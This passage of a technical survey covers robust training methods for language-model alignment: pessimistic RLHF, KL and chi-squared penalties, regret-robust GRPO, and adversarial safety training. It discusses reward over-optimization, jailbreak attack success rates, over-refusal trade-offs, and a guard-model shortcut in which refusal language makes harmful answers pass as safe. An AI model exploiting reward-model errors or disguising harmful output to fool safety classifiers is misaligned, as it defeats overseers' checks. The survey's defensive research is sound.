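| 0.1 | 0.0% | 4.3% | 95.7% | 1.96 | −0.91 |

On the reference model's answers, this reward model has a root-mean-square error of only 0.03, so an ordinary accuracy test would barely detect the mistake. Reweighting the prompts wouldn't reveal it either. Several robust methods for this stage therefore place the ambiguity set around the reward function, so that the adversary chooses the answers' rewards.

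### The case for pessimism

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, study reward models that are linear in fixed features. They first fit the parameters $\hat\theta$ by maximum likelihood, which is ERM with the logistic loss. They then collect all parameters that are statistically compatible with the comparisons and value each policy by its lowest expected reward over that set:

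$$\hat J(\pi) = \hat\theta^\top(\bar\phi_\pi - v) \;-\; f\,\big\|(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1/2}(\bar\phi_\pi - v)\big\|.$$

Here, $\bar\phi_\pi$ is the average feature vector of the policy's answers, $v$ is a fixed reference vector, and $\Sigma$ measures how much the comparisons vary in each direction. $f$ sets the width of the confidence set, and $\lambda$ is a small constant. The second term is a penalty that is large when the policy favors answers unlike those people compared.

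Suppose people have compared answer A with answer B 10,000 times, and A won 60% of the time. They have compared answer C with B only four times, and C won three. With B's score set to zero, the maximum-likelihood scores are 0.41 for A and 1.10 for C, so a policy that picks the highest score gives answer C. But the standard errors are 0.02 for A and 1.15 for C. A pessimistic policy that subtracts a penalty of two standard errors gets 0.36 for A and −1.21 for C, so it gives answer A.

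If C would actually beat B only 30% of the time, it still has an 8% chance of winning at least three comparisons out of four. With 100 such answers and independent comparisons, at least one will almost certainly look better than A. More comparisons of A with B won't prevent this. Language models can produce far more than 100 rarely compared answers, so a policy optimized for the highest score is likely to find some that score well by chance.

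Zhu and colleagues prove that this failure can persist for any number of comparisons $n$. In their example with four answers, the greedy policy's average shortfall from the best answer never drops below 0.1. The pessimistic policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. This guarantee requires only partial coverage, meaning that the data must cover the best policy's answers well but need not cover the others.

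Pessimism is harmful when the best answer has few comparisons. If C beats B 75% of the time, a policy that subtracts two standard errors needs about 40 comparisons between them before it prefers C to A. Collecting those comparisons usually works better than changing the objective. Repeatedly labeling the policy's own new answers does this automatically, because the labels go to the answers the policy is starting to produce.

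### Why a KL penalty can be too weak

The greedy policy in Zhu and colleagues' theorem has no KL penalty. They note that the penalty used in RLHF is a form of pessimism, since it keeps the policy near answers that the data cover. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue that the KL penalty measures the risk poorly. Their theory mostly supports the view that over-optimization happens because algorithms use the information in preference data badly, rather than because the data contain too little of it.

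The argument starts from the reward model's error on the policy's answers. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|\hat r - r^*| \;\le\; \sqrt{C^\pi}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(\hat r - r^*)^2}, \qquad C^\pi = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The coverage coefficient $C^\pi$ is 1 for the reference model and grows as the policy concentrates on answers that the reference model rarely gives. In the three-answer example, a policy that always gives the bad answer has $C^\pi = 10{,}000$. The bound multiplies the error of 0.03 by $\sqrt{10{,}000} = 100$, which gives 3, the policy's actual error. The policy's KL divergence is only $\log 10{,}000 \approx 9.2$, so the KL penalty greatly understates the danger.

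The chi-squared divergence equals $(C^\pi - 1)/2$ and therefore tracks this coefficient directly. Huang and colleagues add it to the KL penalty. This is a limit on how far the policy may move from the reference model, unlike the chi-squared sets of earlier sections, which limit the weights on training examples. If $z$ is the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, setting the derivative of the penalized reward to zero gives

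$$r(x,y) = \beta\,(z + \log z) + \text{a term that depends on the prompt alone}.$$

Chi-squared preference optimization replaces $\log z$ in ordinary DPO with $z + \log z$, which changes only one line of code. The effect is large for rare answers. Under the KL penalty alone, a reward advantage of $20\beta$ makes one answer's ratio $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, times another's. With the combined penalty, the two ratios can differ by at most 20.

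In the three-answer example, the combined penalty at $\beta = 0.1$ gives the good answer 72% of the time and the bad one 0.2% of the time. The true reward is 0.72, compared with −0.91 for KL alone. At $\beta = 0.01$, it is 0.98, compared with −1.00. At larger values of $\beta$, the extra caution lowers the true reward. At $\beta = 0.25$, it is 0.33, compared with 0.78 for KL alone. A developer would therefore have to tune $\beta$ separately for each penalty to compare them fairly.

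Huang and colleagues prove that the amount of data their method needs to match any policy grows with that policy's coverage coefficient. For methods without adequate pessimism, it can grow with the largest coefficient in the policy class. The stronger guarantee also means that the trained policy should never be much worse than the reference model. They show that a popular alternative, DPO with an added supervised loss on the reference model's answers, lacks this guarantee for general policies.

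### When a KL penalty is enough

Later theory seems to contradict this. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that a policy can use the estimated reward directly, without a confidence set, if its objective includes a KL penalty. The best policy for any reward between 0 and 1 gives each answer between $e^{-1/\beta}$ and $e^{1/\beta}$ times the reference model's probability. Such a policy cannot move all its probability to an answer the reference model almost never gives, so data from the reference model cover every candidate policy to some extent.

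Wu and colleagues measure the shortfall in the KL-regularized objective, while Huang and colleagues measure it in true reward. In the three-answer example at $\beta = 1$, a policy trained on the true reward would score 0.23, the same as the policy trained on the learned reward. The mistake in the learned reward does no harm because neither policy moves far enough to exploit it. At $\beta = 0.1$, the policy trained on the true reward would score almost 1.00, so the same mistake lowers the score by 1.9.

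The guarantees weaken as $\beta$ shrinks. Wu and colleagues' bound for online learning contains a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, which is 2.7 at $\beta = 1$, about 22,000 at 0.1 and 485 million at 0.05. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) describes a similar exponential dependence for learning from fixed data, but cites a pessimistic method whose data requirement grows only polynomially in $1/\beta$. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) also concludes that pessimism provably helps under a KL-regularized objective.

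The amount of data needed also depends on the choice of divergence. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) proves that with a KL penalty, the data requirement must grow in proportion to the best policy's coverage coefficient. For strongly convex divergences, including chi-squared, it proves nearly matching bounds that don't depend on coverage. These results also concern the regularized objective, so they don't guarantee a high true reward.

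Extra pessimism is therefore unnecessary when the KL penalty is large relative to the range of rewards, but it becomes useful when a good policy has to move far from the reference model. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), removing the KL penalty from PPO on an ordinary reward model lowered the win rate from 40.2% to 7.2% and raised the KL divergence from 9.2 to 192.6. The paper argues that the penalty also excludes good policies far from the reference model. It instead makes the reward model pessimistic and then trains the policy without a penalty.

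### Robust PPO

Mandal and colleagues keep the reward function fixed and place a total variation uncertainty set around the prompt distribution.

1. Draw a batch of prompts and let the current policy answer each one.

2. Compute the value of each answer, which is its learned reward minus the KL penalty.

3. Find the weights within the radius that make the average value as low as possible, and update the policy with those weights.

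The practical implementation uses PPO and multiplies its estimated rewards by the weights, which worked slightly better in early tests than weighting the policy loss. The convergence theorem covers a different algorithm, natural policy gradient, and assumes that the policy's answers already overlap with those of the best policy. Halving the error requires batches about 16 times as large.

The third step compares scores across prompts, which raises the same problem as comparing rewards across groups. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to one prompt would not change the reward model's fit or the best policy under ordinary PPO, but it could lead the adversary to give that prompt less weight for no good reason. Subtracting the reference model's average score for each prompt again fixes this.

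The table gives percent accuracy for Gemma-2B after training on 5,000 comparisons, based on which existing answer has the higher probability under the policy.

| Radius | Training source | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary PPO) | 59.8 ± 0.2 | 66.9 ± 0.5 | 59.9 ± 0.3 |
| 0.1 | 59.8 ± 0.4 | 68.1 ± 0.3 | 61.6 ± 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 59.6 ± 0.2 | 66.2 ± 0.7 | 59.5 ± 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 59.9 ± 0.2 | 67.1 ± 0.3 | 59.6 ± 0.3 |
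| 0.6 | 60.3 ± 0.3 | 67.9 ± 0.5 | 59.4 ± 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 60.2 ± 0.3 | 66.7 ± 0.7 | 59.6 ± 0.4 |
| 1.0 | 59.8 ± 0.1 | 66.4 ± 0.3 | 59.6 ± 0.2 |

Robust PPO does best on the two outside sets at a radius of 0.1, with gains of 1.2 points on HHH-Alignment and 1.7 points on MT-Bench. If the errors are standard errors, these gains are about 2.1 and 1.6 standard errors. They are also the best results from six radii. Accuracy does not rise or fall steadily with the radius. At 0.2, robust PPO scores below ordinary PPO on all three sets, and on MT-Bench only the smallest radius improves on ordinary PPO. Even a real gain could come from the robust reward models these runs use rather than from robust PPO.

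In a single run on RewardBench, the average score was 52.3% at a radius of 0.1, compared with 48.7% for ordinary PPO. Most of that gain came from math comparisons, where accuracy rose from 14.1% to 38.3%, still below chance. Average accuracy on code fell from about 78% to 73%. These tests don't evaluate answers the policy writes, so they provide no evidence about over-optimization.

### Reward-model ensembles

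Earlier work used several reward models to guard against the errors of any one of them (Coste et al., 2024, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*; Eisenstein et al., 2024, *Helping or Herding? Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but Do Not Eliminate Reward Hacking*). The most cautious version scores each answer by the lowest reward that any model gives it, which is DRO over a finite list of reward functions. A milder version uses the average reward minus a multiple of the variance between models.

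Both versions rely on disagreement among the models. If one of five models overrates an answer, the minimum removes the error. But if all five learned from comparisons in which longer answers tended to win, they may all overrate the same long answer, in which case even the ensemble's worst-case score is too high.

### Worst-case value and worst-case regret

Wang and colleagues argue that standard DRO optimizes the wrong quantity. It maximizes a policy's worst-case reward, even if every other policy would do just as badly in that case. They instead minimize regret, the gap in reward between the chosen policy and the best policy under the same reward function.

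Their ambiguity set lets the adversary change the learned rewards $\hat r_i$ of the answers to a prompt by at most $\delta$ in total. Lowering the reward of answer $i$ by one unit costs a policy its probability $\pi_i$. To reduce the policy's value, the adversary therefore spends the whole budget on the most likely answer:

$$\text{worst-case value} = \sum_i \pi_i \hat r_i - \delta \max_i \pi_i.$$

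The penalty depends only on the largest probability the policy assigns to any answer, regardless of how the reward model ranks that answer. The policy can therefore reduce the penalty only by spreading probability more evenly across answers.

To increase regret, the adversary picks a rival answer $i$ and raises its reward by $\delta$. A policy that always gave this answer would gain $\delta$, while the chosen policy gains only $\delta\pi_i$. Lowering the reward of some other answer cannot widen the gap by more, so

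$$\text{worst-case regret} = \delta + \max_i\,(\hat r_i - \delta \pi_i) - \sum_i \pi_i \hat r_i.$$

The maximum now depends on how the learned reward ranks the answers. An answer with a high learned reward is a strong candidate for the maximum unless the policy already gives it substantial probability, while an answer with a low learned reward is a weak candidate even if the policy gives it little or no probability.

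Suppose three answers have learned rewards of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2, and the budget is 2. Under standard DRO, the best policy splits its probability evenly among the top one, two or three answers. The worst-case values of these policies are $1.0 - 2 = -1.0$, $0.9 - 1 = -0.1$ and $0.67 - 0.67 = 0$. Standard DRO therefore gives all three answers equal probability, which discards everything the reward model has learned about this prompt.

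The regret version makes the three quantities $\hat r_i - 2\pi_i$ equal. Since the rewards add up to 2 and the probabilities to 1, each quantity must be zero, which gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1.

| Policy | Probabilities | Value under the learned reward | Worst-case value | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 1.80 |
| Standard DRO | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 1.67 |
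| Regret-robust | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.84 | −0.16 | 1.16 |

The regret-robust policy has a worst-case value 0.16 lower than standard DRO and a learned reward 0.17 higher. It also changes more gradually as the budget grows. Standard DRO is greedy up to a budget of 0.2, splits evenly between the top two answers up to 1.4, and is uniform beyond that. The regret-robust policy gives the top two answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 at a budget of 0.5. Even at a budget of 10, it slightly favors the better answers, with probabilities of about 0.37, 0.35 and 0.29.

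### What a correct ranking implies

Wang and colleagues prove that the regret-robust policy earns at least as much true reward as standard DRO if the reward model ranks every answer correctly, even when it misjudges how much better one answer is than another. They do this by showing that the regret-robust policy always puts at least as much probability as standard DRO on the top answer, on the top two combined, and so on down the ranking.

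The assumption removes most of the reason to be robust. If the ranking is correct, the greedy policy always gives the best answer and beats both methods. The theorem therefore shows that the regret version gives up less performance for robustness in cases where robustness was not needed.

When the reward model ranks the answers wrongly, the order of the policies by reward can change. Suppose the true rewards in the example are 0.2, 0.8 and 1.0, so the reward model has swapped the best and worst answers. These differ from the learned rewards by 1.6 in total, which is within the budget. Standard DRO then earns 0.67, the regret version 0.52 and the greedy policy 0.20. Which robust method is better depends on how far the developer can trust the ranking.

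A second comparison accounts for training data coverage. Standard DRO's error bound depends on how heavily the best policy relies on poorly covered answers, whereas the regret bound depends on how much that policy differs from its plausible rivals on those answers, so shared risks cancel. The regret bound is often smaller, but it can be larger when the rivals rely on quite different answers.

Regret robustness also differs from the pessimism of the earlier subsections in what counts as safe. With a very large budget, it leads to a uniform distribution over all possible answers, which for a language model means random text, whereas a very large KL or chi-squared penalty leads back to the reference model. Wang and colleagues' practical algorithm avoids the uniform distribution partly because it can only reward answers that the policy has produced.

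### Regret-robust training in practice

A language model has too many possible answers to list, so the algorithm uses samples. It adds a bonus to the GRPO rewards.

1. Draw 16 answers to each prompt and score them with the reward model.

2. Rescale the probabilities of these answers so that they sum to one within the group.

3. Add a bonus that favors answers with a high score and a low probability. The hard version gives the entire bonus to the answer with the largest $\hat r_i - \delta\pi_i$, and the soft version spreads it across the group.

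4. Continue with the usual GRPO update.

In the dynamic version, the budget grows in proportion to the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, because the reward model is likely to become less accurate as the policy moves away.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on prompts from HH-RLHF for 300 updates with five random seeds. A model with about 184 million parameters provided the learned reward, and a larger reward model served as the evaluator. The two reward models agreed on 85.7% of 5,000 test pairs. The table lists each method's highest gain according to the evaluator, with the learned-reward gain and the KL divergence at the same point.

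| Method | Peak evaluator gain | Learned-reward gain | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret-robust, soft and dynamic | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32.5 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 38.8 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27.2 |
| Regret-robust, hard | 1.17 | 2.42 | 29.1 |
| Ensemble, variance penalty | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36.2 |
| Ensemble, average | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33.3 |
| Standard DRO | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33.3 |

Standard DRO did much worse than GRPO, as the three-answer example suggests. Both regret-robust versions clearly beat standard DRO, which supports the argument for using regret rather than value. Part of the gap between standard DRO and the best version may come from standard DRO's fixed budget.

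The evidence that regret-robust training improves on ordinary training is weaker. The hard version, which follows the theory most directly, scored below both GRPO and PPO. The researchers found the winning version by searching about 40 combinations of budget, temperature and bonus type, using the same evaluator that produced the final scores. They describe no comparable search for GRPO or PPO. The winning version beat GRPO by 0.16, but they report no standard errors for the peak scores.

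Under the published formula, the soft bonus may also be too small to have much effect on training. With a budget of 40 and equal scores, 16 equally likely answers each receive a bonus of 2.5. If the log-probability of one answer is lower by 10, every bonus falls below 0.002. In a 128-token answer, that is a difference of less than 0.1 per token, so most groups should contain such an answer. Even at a budget of 300, the largest bonus would be about 0.015. If the code follows the formula, soft training is almost the same as GRPO, and its lead needs another explanation. Recording the bonus during training would show whether it is this small.

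The ensemble results are also hard to interpret because the five members were small language encoders, different from the model that supplied the reward for GRPO. Their low scores may reflect weaker reward models rather than a flaw in ensembles. The variance penalty added only 0.06 to the plain average.

No method in the experiment used a KL penalty, although according to the theory above it is the main existing protection against over-optimization. A GRPO run with a tuned penalty is therefore the most important missing baseline. The peak scores are also realistic only if a developer knows when to stop training. Without a reliable evaluator, the developer would have to choose a stopping point in advance and might miss the peak of any of these curves.

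The evaluator is a learned model, and it labeled the 20,000 comparisons used to fine-tune the training reward. The two models may share mistakes, and an answer that exploits a shared mistake counts as an improvement. The experiment also does not show how the method performs with larger policies or answers longer than 128 tokens.

Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with reward models of different quality. With a larger reward model that agreed with the evaluator on 95.2% of pairs, the methods performed much more alike. With an untuned model that agreed on 73.6%, over-optimization was more severe and the methods differed more. A developer who can obtain a better reward model should therefore try that first, since it leaves fewer errors for any policy to exploit.

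## Safety fine-tuning against harmful requests

Some users look for harmful requests that the model fails to refuse. Suppose there are 100 kinds of harmful request, and a model always refuses 99 of them and always answers the last. Its average failure rate across the kinds is 1%, but once people find the kind it answers, most harmful requests will be of that kind. The worst case is therefore a more realistic training target for safety than for differences in taste or topic.

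Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, tested on 100 harmful behaviors a version of Llama-3-8B that had undergone standard adversarial training. Averaged over five types of attack, 21% of attempts succeeded, but for 88% of the behaviors at least one type of attack worked. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) similarly objects that safety training that limits only the expected harm guarantees nothing about the worst outcomes.

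The distributions considered for the worst case have to include harmless requests as well as harmful ones. A model that refuses everything has the lowest possible loss on every harmful prompt, so it is optimal under any reweighting of those prompts.

### Two adversaries

Safety researchers use two adversaries, which they can combine. In adversarial training, the first adversary moves each harmful prompt's embedding in the direction that makes a harmful answer more likely, and the model learns to refuse the altered prompt. This is a form of Wasserstein DRO if each prompt can move by at most a fixed distance, though the sets described earlier limit the average movement instead. The second adversary changes the prompts' weights without altering the prompts themselves, as in divergence-based DRO.

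With both, the training objective is

$$\min_\theta \max_{q} \sum_i q_i \max_{\delta_i} \ell(\theta;\, x_i + \delta_i),$$

where $\delta_i$ is the change to prompt $i$ and $q_i$ is its weight. Ordinary adversarial training keeps the weights equal, so it is a worst case over small changes to each prompt but an average over prompts.

Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, add a second adversary, which reweights the examples, to existing adversarial training. Their method, WARDEN, uses KL weights and leaves the perturbations, optimizer and training budget unchanged, so comparing it with the original training isolates the effect of reweighting much better than most comparisons do.

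They test it mainly with two base methods. CAT (continuous adversarial training) lowers the probability of a harmful answer relative to a refusal and adds an ordinary loss on harmless data. CAPO applies the IPO loss described earlier to the altered prompts. It uses no harmless data and relies on the loss to keep the model close to its starting point.

### What reweighting adds

The table gives the average attack success rate across four attack types and the score on 40 simple harmless queries, both in percent. WARDEN either learns the temperature of the KL weights gradually or recomputes it for every batch.

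| Model | Base method | Attack success: base | Learned | Recomputed | Harmless score: base | Learned | Recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | CAPO | 22.6 | 19.8 | 12.1 | 97.5 | 55.0 | 47.5 |
| Zephyr-7B | CAT | 7.5 | 3.9 | 6.3 | 90.0 | 100 | 97.5 |
| Mistral-7B | CAPO | 44.1 | 38.6 | 20.6 | 97.5 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| Mistral-7B | CAT | 10.0 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 100 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | CAPO | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 85.0 | 97.5 | 97.5 |
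| Llama-2-7B | CAT | 10.6 | 7.8 | 6.5 | 97.5 | 97.5 | 97.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | CAT | 6.3 | 0.0 | 4.5 | 100 | 65.0 | 100 |

Both versions of WARDEN reduced successful attacks wherever the base method left any. The most convincing result is CAPO on Mistral-7B, where attack success more than halved and the model failed only one more harmless query. On direct harmful requests alone, successful attacks fell from 27 out of 40 to 13, a drop too large for the choice of test prompts to explain.

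The similar-looking gain on Zephyr-7B came with a much larger drop in helpfulness on harmless queries. The reweighted model handled only 19 of the 40 properly, compared with 39 for plain CAPO. On Llama-3-8B, the version that blocked every attack also failed 14 harmless queries that the base model had handled. In both cases, some of the extra safety comes from the model being less likely to help with any request.

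The other gains are hard to separate from noise. The tests used 40 harmful prompts, so for most types of attack a single prompt shifts the result by 2.5 points, and reliably detecting a 5-point difference takes far more than 40 prompts. The CAT baseline released by its developers and the version that Zhang and colleagues retrained differ by 2.5 points on Zephyr-7B and 5 points on Llama-3-8B. The released CAT version of Llama-3-8B has an attack success rate of 1.3%, compared with 4.5% for WARDEN with a recomputed temperature, but it also scores lower on harmless queries (85%).

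A third base method, MixAT, also trains on altered text. Few attacks succeeded against MixAT alone, so WARDEN had little to improve. Adding WARDEN lowered average attack success from 1.3% to zero on Zephyr-7B and from 3.1% to 1.3% on Llama-3-8B, without a loss on harmless queries.

Most of the protection comes from the adversary that changes the prompts. On Mistral-7B, attack success was 85% before any adversarial training. CAT lowered it by 75 points, and reweighting lowered it by about 4 more. On both Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B, CAT without reweighting also allowed fewer successful attacks than the best CAPO version of WARDEN and scored higher on harmless queries. A developer with harmless training data would therefore gain more by switching from CAPO to CAT than by adding DRO to CAPO.

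WARDEN also received more tuning than the base methods. Zhang and colleagues chose its radius, temperature rule and a small stabilizing constant separately for each model, but kept the inherited settings for the base methods. CAPO's squared loss has a steeper slope for pairs further from its target, so giving those pairs more weight tends to make each update larger. Testing plain CAPO with a higher learning rate would show whether the gain comes from the choice of prompts or from larger steps.

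### The radius and the temperature

In an ablation of CAPO on Mistral-7B, attack success was lowest at a KL radius of about 0.1 and rose again at larger radii, while general ability changed little. At 0.1, the hardest tenth of a batch can receive about 26% of the weight, so the best setting allowed moderate reweighting.

How the temperature was set seemed to matter more. Recomputing it for every batch avoids the drift toward ERM that a fixed temperature causes. Average attack success was 20.6% with a recomputed temperature, 36.9% with a learned one that started at 5, and 53.6% with one fixed at 5.

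The fixed version did worse than plain CAPO, at 44.1%, even though it should behave increasingly like it as the temperature rises. The 17-point gap between the fixed and learned versions is also surprisingly large. In the published update, the learned parameter can fall by at most the learning rate times the radius at each step. With this model's settings, that is 0.0001 per step, or 0.1 over 1,000 steps, although an adaptive optimizer could move it faster. If the parameter stayed close to 5, the two versions were almost the same algorithm, and the gap would mostly reflect variation between runs. The results don't include the spread across random seeds, so repeating these runs is the most useful next experiment.

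### Prompts that are missing from the data

Reweighting cannot add prompts that are missing from the data, so WARDEN does not guarantee robustness to very different attacks, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Small changes to an embedding may not cover a very different wording of the same request either.

Hu and colleagues argue that these missing prompts are the main weakness of current adversarial training. They divide its error into two parts, one from failing to find the worst change to each prompt and the other from failing to cover the harmful requests that people could write. Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), addresses the second part by using a generative model to write new harmful prompts. It then applies CAT to these prompts and adds a KL penalty that keeps answers to ordinary conversations close to the original model's.

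If the robust loss never exceeds $M$ and the generated prompts differ from real ones by an average total variation distance of at most $\varepsilon$, the loss on generated prompts is within $2M\varepsilon$ of the loss on real ones. This bound is useful only if $\varepsilon$ is small, which is hard to check because nobody knows the true distribution of harmful requests.

The experiments on Llama-3-8B separate the effects of new prompts and embedding changes. The table gives attack success rates for two of the five attack types and for all five together, where a behavior counts as broken if any of them succeeds. The last column gives the share of the 250 safe but risky-sounding prompts in XSTest that the model answers. All figures are percentages.

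| Training | Generated-prompt attack | Random-variation attack | Any of five attacks | Safe prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 99 | 100 | 66.0 |
| Embedding changes only (CAT) | 88 | 0 | 88 | 46.4 |
| New prompts only | 23 | 88 | 88 | 53.6 |
| Both (DAT) | 32 | 0 | 36 | 46.4 |

Each component of DAT addressed weaknesses that the other did not. On Llama-3-8B, attacks succeeded on 36% of harmful behaviors against DAT, compared with 77% to 94% against the other defenses tested. On Qwen2.5-14B, they succeeded on 18% against DAT and 75% to 93% against the others. DAT answered as many safe prompts as CAT on Llama-3-8B but fewer on Qwen2.5-14B (46.4% versus 54.4%).

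These differences are far larger than any improvement reweighting achieved over CAT, but they depend heavily on the generated-prompt attack. That attack uses the same technique that produced DAT's training prompts, though for a different list of harmful behaviors. The other four attacks had almost the same average success rate against DAT and CAT on Llama-3-8B, 4.5% and 4.3%. The experiment shows that adding a kind of prompt missing from the training data protects against that kind, but it provides much less evidence about kinds the generator would not produce.

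Raising the number of generated prompts per harmful behavior from 1 to 16 reduced the success rate of the generated-prompt attack from 54% to 22%, while the share of safe prompts answered stayed near 40%. The main DAT model also used 16 prompts per behavior. It answered more of the safe prompts, but the attack succeeded 32% of the time, so there was a trade-off between answering safe prompts and resisting the attack.

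The type of prompt also mattered. DAT generates 1,000 candidates per behavior and keeps the 16 to which the undefended model responds most harmfully. When Hu and colleagues instead kept the 16 least effective candidates, 61% of attacks succeeded, compared with 22% when they kept the 16 most effective, at the same level of compliance. A single effective prompt per behavior worked better than 16 ineffective ones. This selection resembles DRO's emphasis on hard examples, but it draws from newly generated prompts. WARDEN's weights could be applied to DAT's training set, but neither study tests that combination.

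### A shortcut in safety classifiers

Many developers also use a separate classifier, or guard model, to check answers for harmful content. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found that some guard models are more likely to rate an answer safe if it contains refusal language, even when the rest of the answer is harmful.

The cause appears to be the training data. WildGuardMix, a common training set for guards, contains 21,286 answers to harmful prompts. Of these, 10,651 are refusals, all labeled harmless. A guard trained on this set changed its classification of 37.7% of harmful answers when they also contained refusal language, compared with 0.7% when they contained unrelated sentences. Two guards trained on a second dataset, GR-Train, changed their classification of 21.7% and 16.0% of harmful answers containing refusal language.

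Group DRO seems well suited to this problem, with groups defined by whether an answer contains a refusal and whether it is harmful. Feng and colleagues cite Sagawa's group DRO paper but do not test the method. It could not work directly on WildGuardMix, because the group that contradicts the shortcut has no examples.

Of the 43,074 answers in GR-Train, 114 are harmful answers with a refusal. If group DRO gave these a quarter of the total weight, each would count about 94 times as much as under ERM. That makes memorization more likely, but group DRO succeeded on Waterbirds with only 56 images in its smallest group, so the experiment is worth running with strong regularization. The 114 labels should be checked first, since a few mistakes would greatly influence training.

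Feng and colleagues instead switch off a small share of each guard's internal components, chosen because they carry the shortcut. Across seven guards, the average reversal rate fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, and ordinary accuracy, measured by F1, changed by only 0.3 points. Better data may also help. Two guards were trained on data derived from Aegis2, which includes 5,200 added safe answers that do more than refuse. They reversed their verdicts about 5% of the time, close to the rate for unrelated sentences. They differ from the other guards in more than their data, so this comparison is only suggestive.

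### Counting over-refusal in the worst case

In WARDEN's objective, the adversary can reweight only harmful prompts. CAT adds its loss on harmless data separately, with a fixed weight, and CAPO has no such loss, so the adversary doesn't adjust its weights when the model begins to refuse too much. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) recommends measuring excessive refusal and compliance with harmful requests separately.

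Treating the harmless queries as one more group changes several of WARDEN's results. In the next table, each model's worst case is the larger of its failure rate under the most successful attack and its failure rate on harmless queries, both in percent.

| Model | Training | Most successful attack | Failed harmless queries | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | CAT | 22.5 | 0.0 | 22.5 |
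| | WARDEN, learned | 0.0 | 35.0 | 35.0 |
| | WARDEN, recomputed | 17.5 | 0.0 | 17.5 |
| Zephyr-7B | CAPO | 30.0 | 2.5 | 30.0 |
| | WARDEN, recomputed | 17.5 | 52.5 | 52.5 |
| Mistral-7B | CAPO | 67.5 | 2.5 | 67.5 |
| | WARDEN, recomputed | 32.5 | 5.0 | 32.5 |

When harmful answers and failed harmless queries count equally, as in the table, the Llama-3-8B model that blocked every attack ranks last of the three Llama-3-8B models. WARDEN does worse than plain CAPO on Zephyr-7B but still does clearly better on Mistral-7B. Many developers would reject this equal weighting. On Zephyr-7B, WARDEN does better than plain CAPO if a harmful answer counts more than 1.75 times as much as a failed harmless query.

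To train for this worst case, a developer needs losses that are comparable between groups. The usual loss, the negative log-probability of the target answer, isn't comparable between harmful and harmless requests. A model can become almost certain of a stock refusal, but a helpful answer can be worded in many ways, so its loss stays high even for a model that always helps. Training would then tend to put all the weight on the harmless group, as it would with a divided group.

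One solution is to measure only the decision to refuse. If $p(x)$ is the probability that the model refuses prompt $x$, the objective becomes

$$\min_\theta \max_{0 \le w \le 1}\; w\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\big[-\log p(x)\big] + (1-w)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}\big[-\log(1-p(x))\big].$$

Both losses are now zero for a model that always decides correctly. The developer still needs an ordinary loss on full answers to preserve their quality.

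If the harmless group contains only general instructions, its average loss can hide severe over-refusal of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, so these prompts should be a separate group. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* compares about 22,000 general instructions with 248 harmless prompts made by removing the harmful intent from harmful training prompts. After training on the harmful prompts and the general instructions, an uncensored Llama-3 model refused 99.9% of the difficult harmless prompts in OR-Bench, up from 16.8%. With the 248 matched prompts instead of the general instructions, it refused 59.2%, but attack success on one benchmark was 8.0% rather than 1.4%.

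Presenting harmless training prompts in the same forms as harmful ones is not enough to prevent over-refusal. In *Refusing Intent, Not Form*, Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on harmful requests presented in several ways, such as role-play, and its refusal rate on OR-Bench's harmless prompts rose from 25.7% to 65.6%. The rate was 72.7% when they added plain harmless requests to the training data, and 76.0% when they presented those requests in the same ways as the harmful ones.

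The more successful method uses groups but not group DRO. Each group contains one request in several forms, and the training answers begin by stating the underlying request. A score compares the likelihood of refusing with the likelihood of helping at the point where the model does one or the other. One penalty reduces the variance of this score within a group, and another pushes the group's average toward refusal for harmful requests and toward help for harmless ones. Refusal of harmless prompts fell to 17.4%, while refusal of harmful requests rose from 22.1% to 46.7%. Neither penalty alone brought refusal of harmless prompts below its starting level.

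This result depends on the target margin between refusing and helping, and on the model. A smaller margin raised over-refusal to 29.3%, and two larger ones raised it to 49.4% and 61.3%. Across three models and two sources of harmful prompts, OR-Bench refusals fell below their starting level only for the two Qwen models. Wu and colleagues cite group DRO but do not compare it with their penalties. Their groups would make a good test of group DRO.

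### Over-refusal as a constraint

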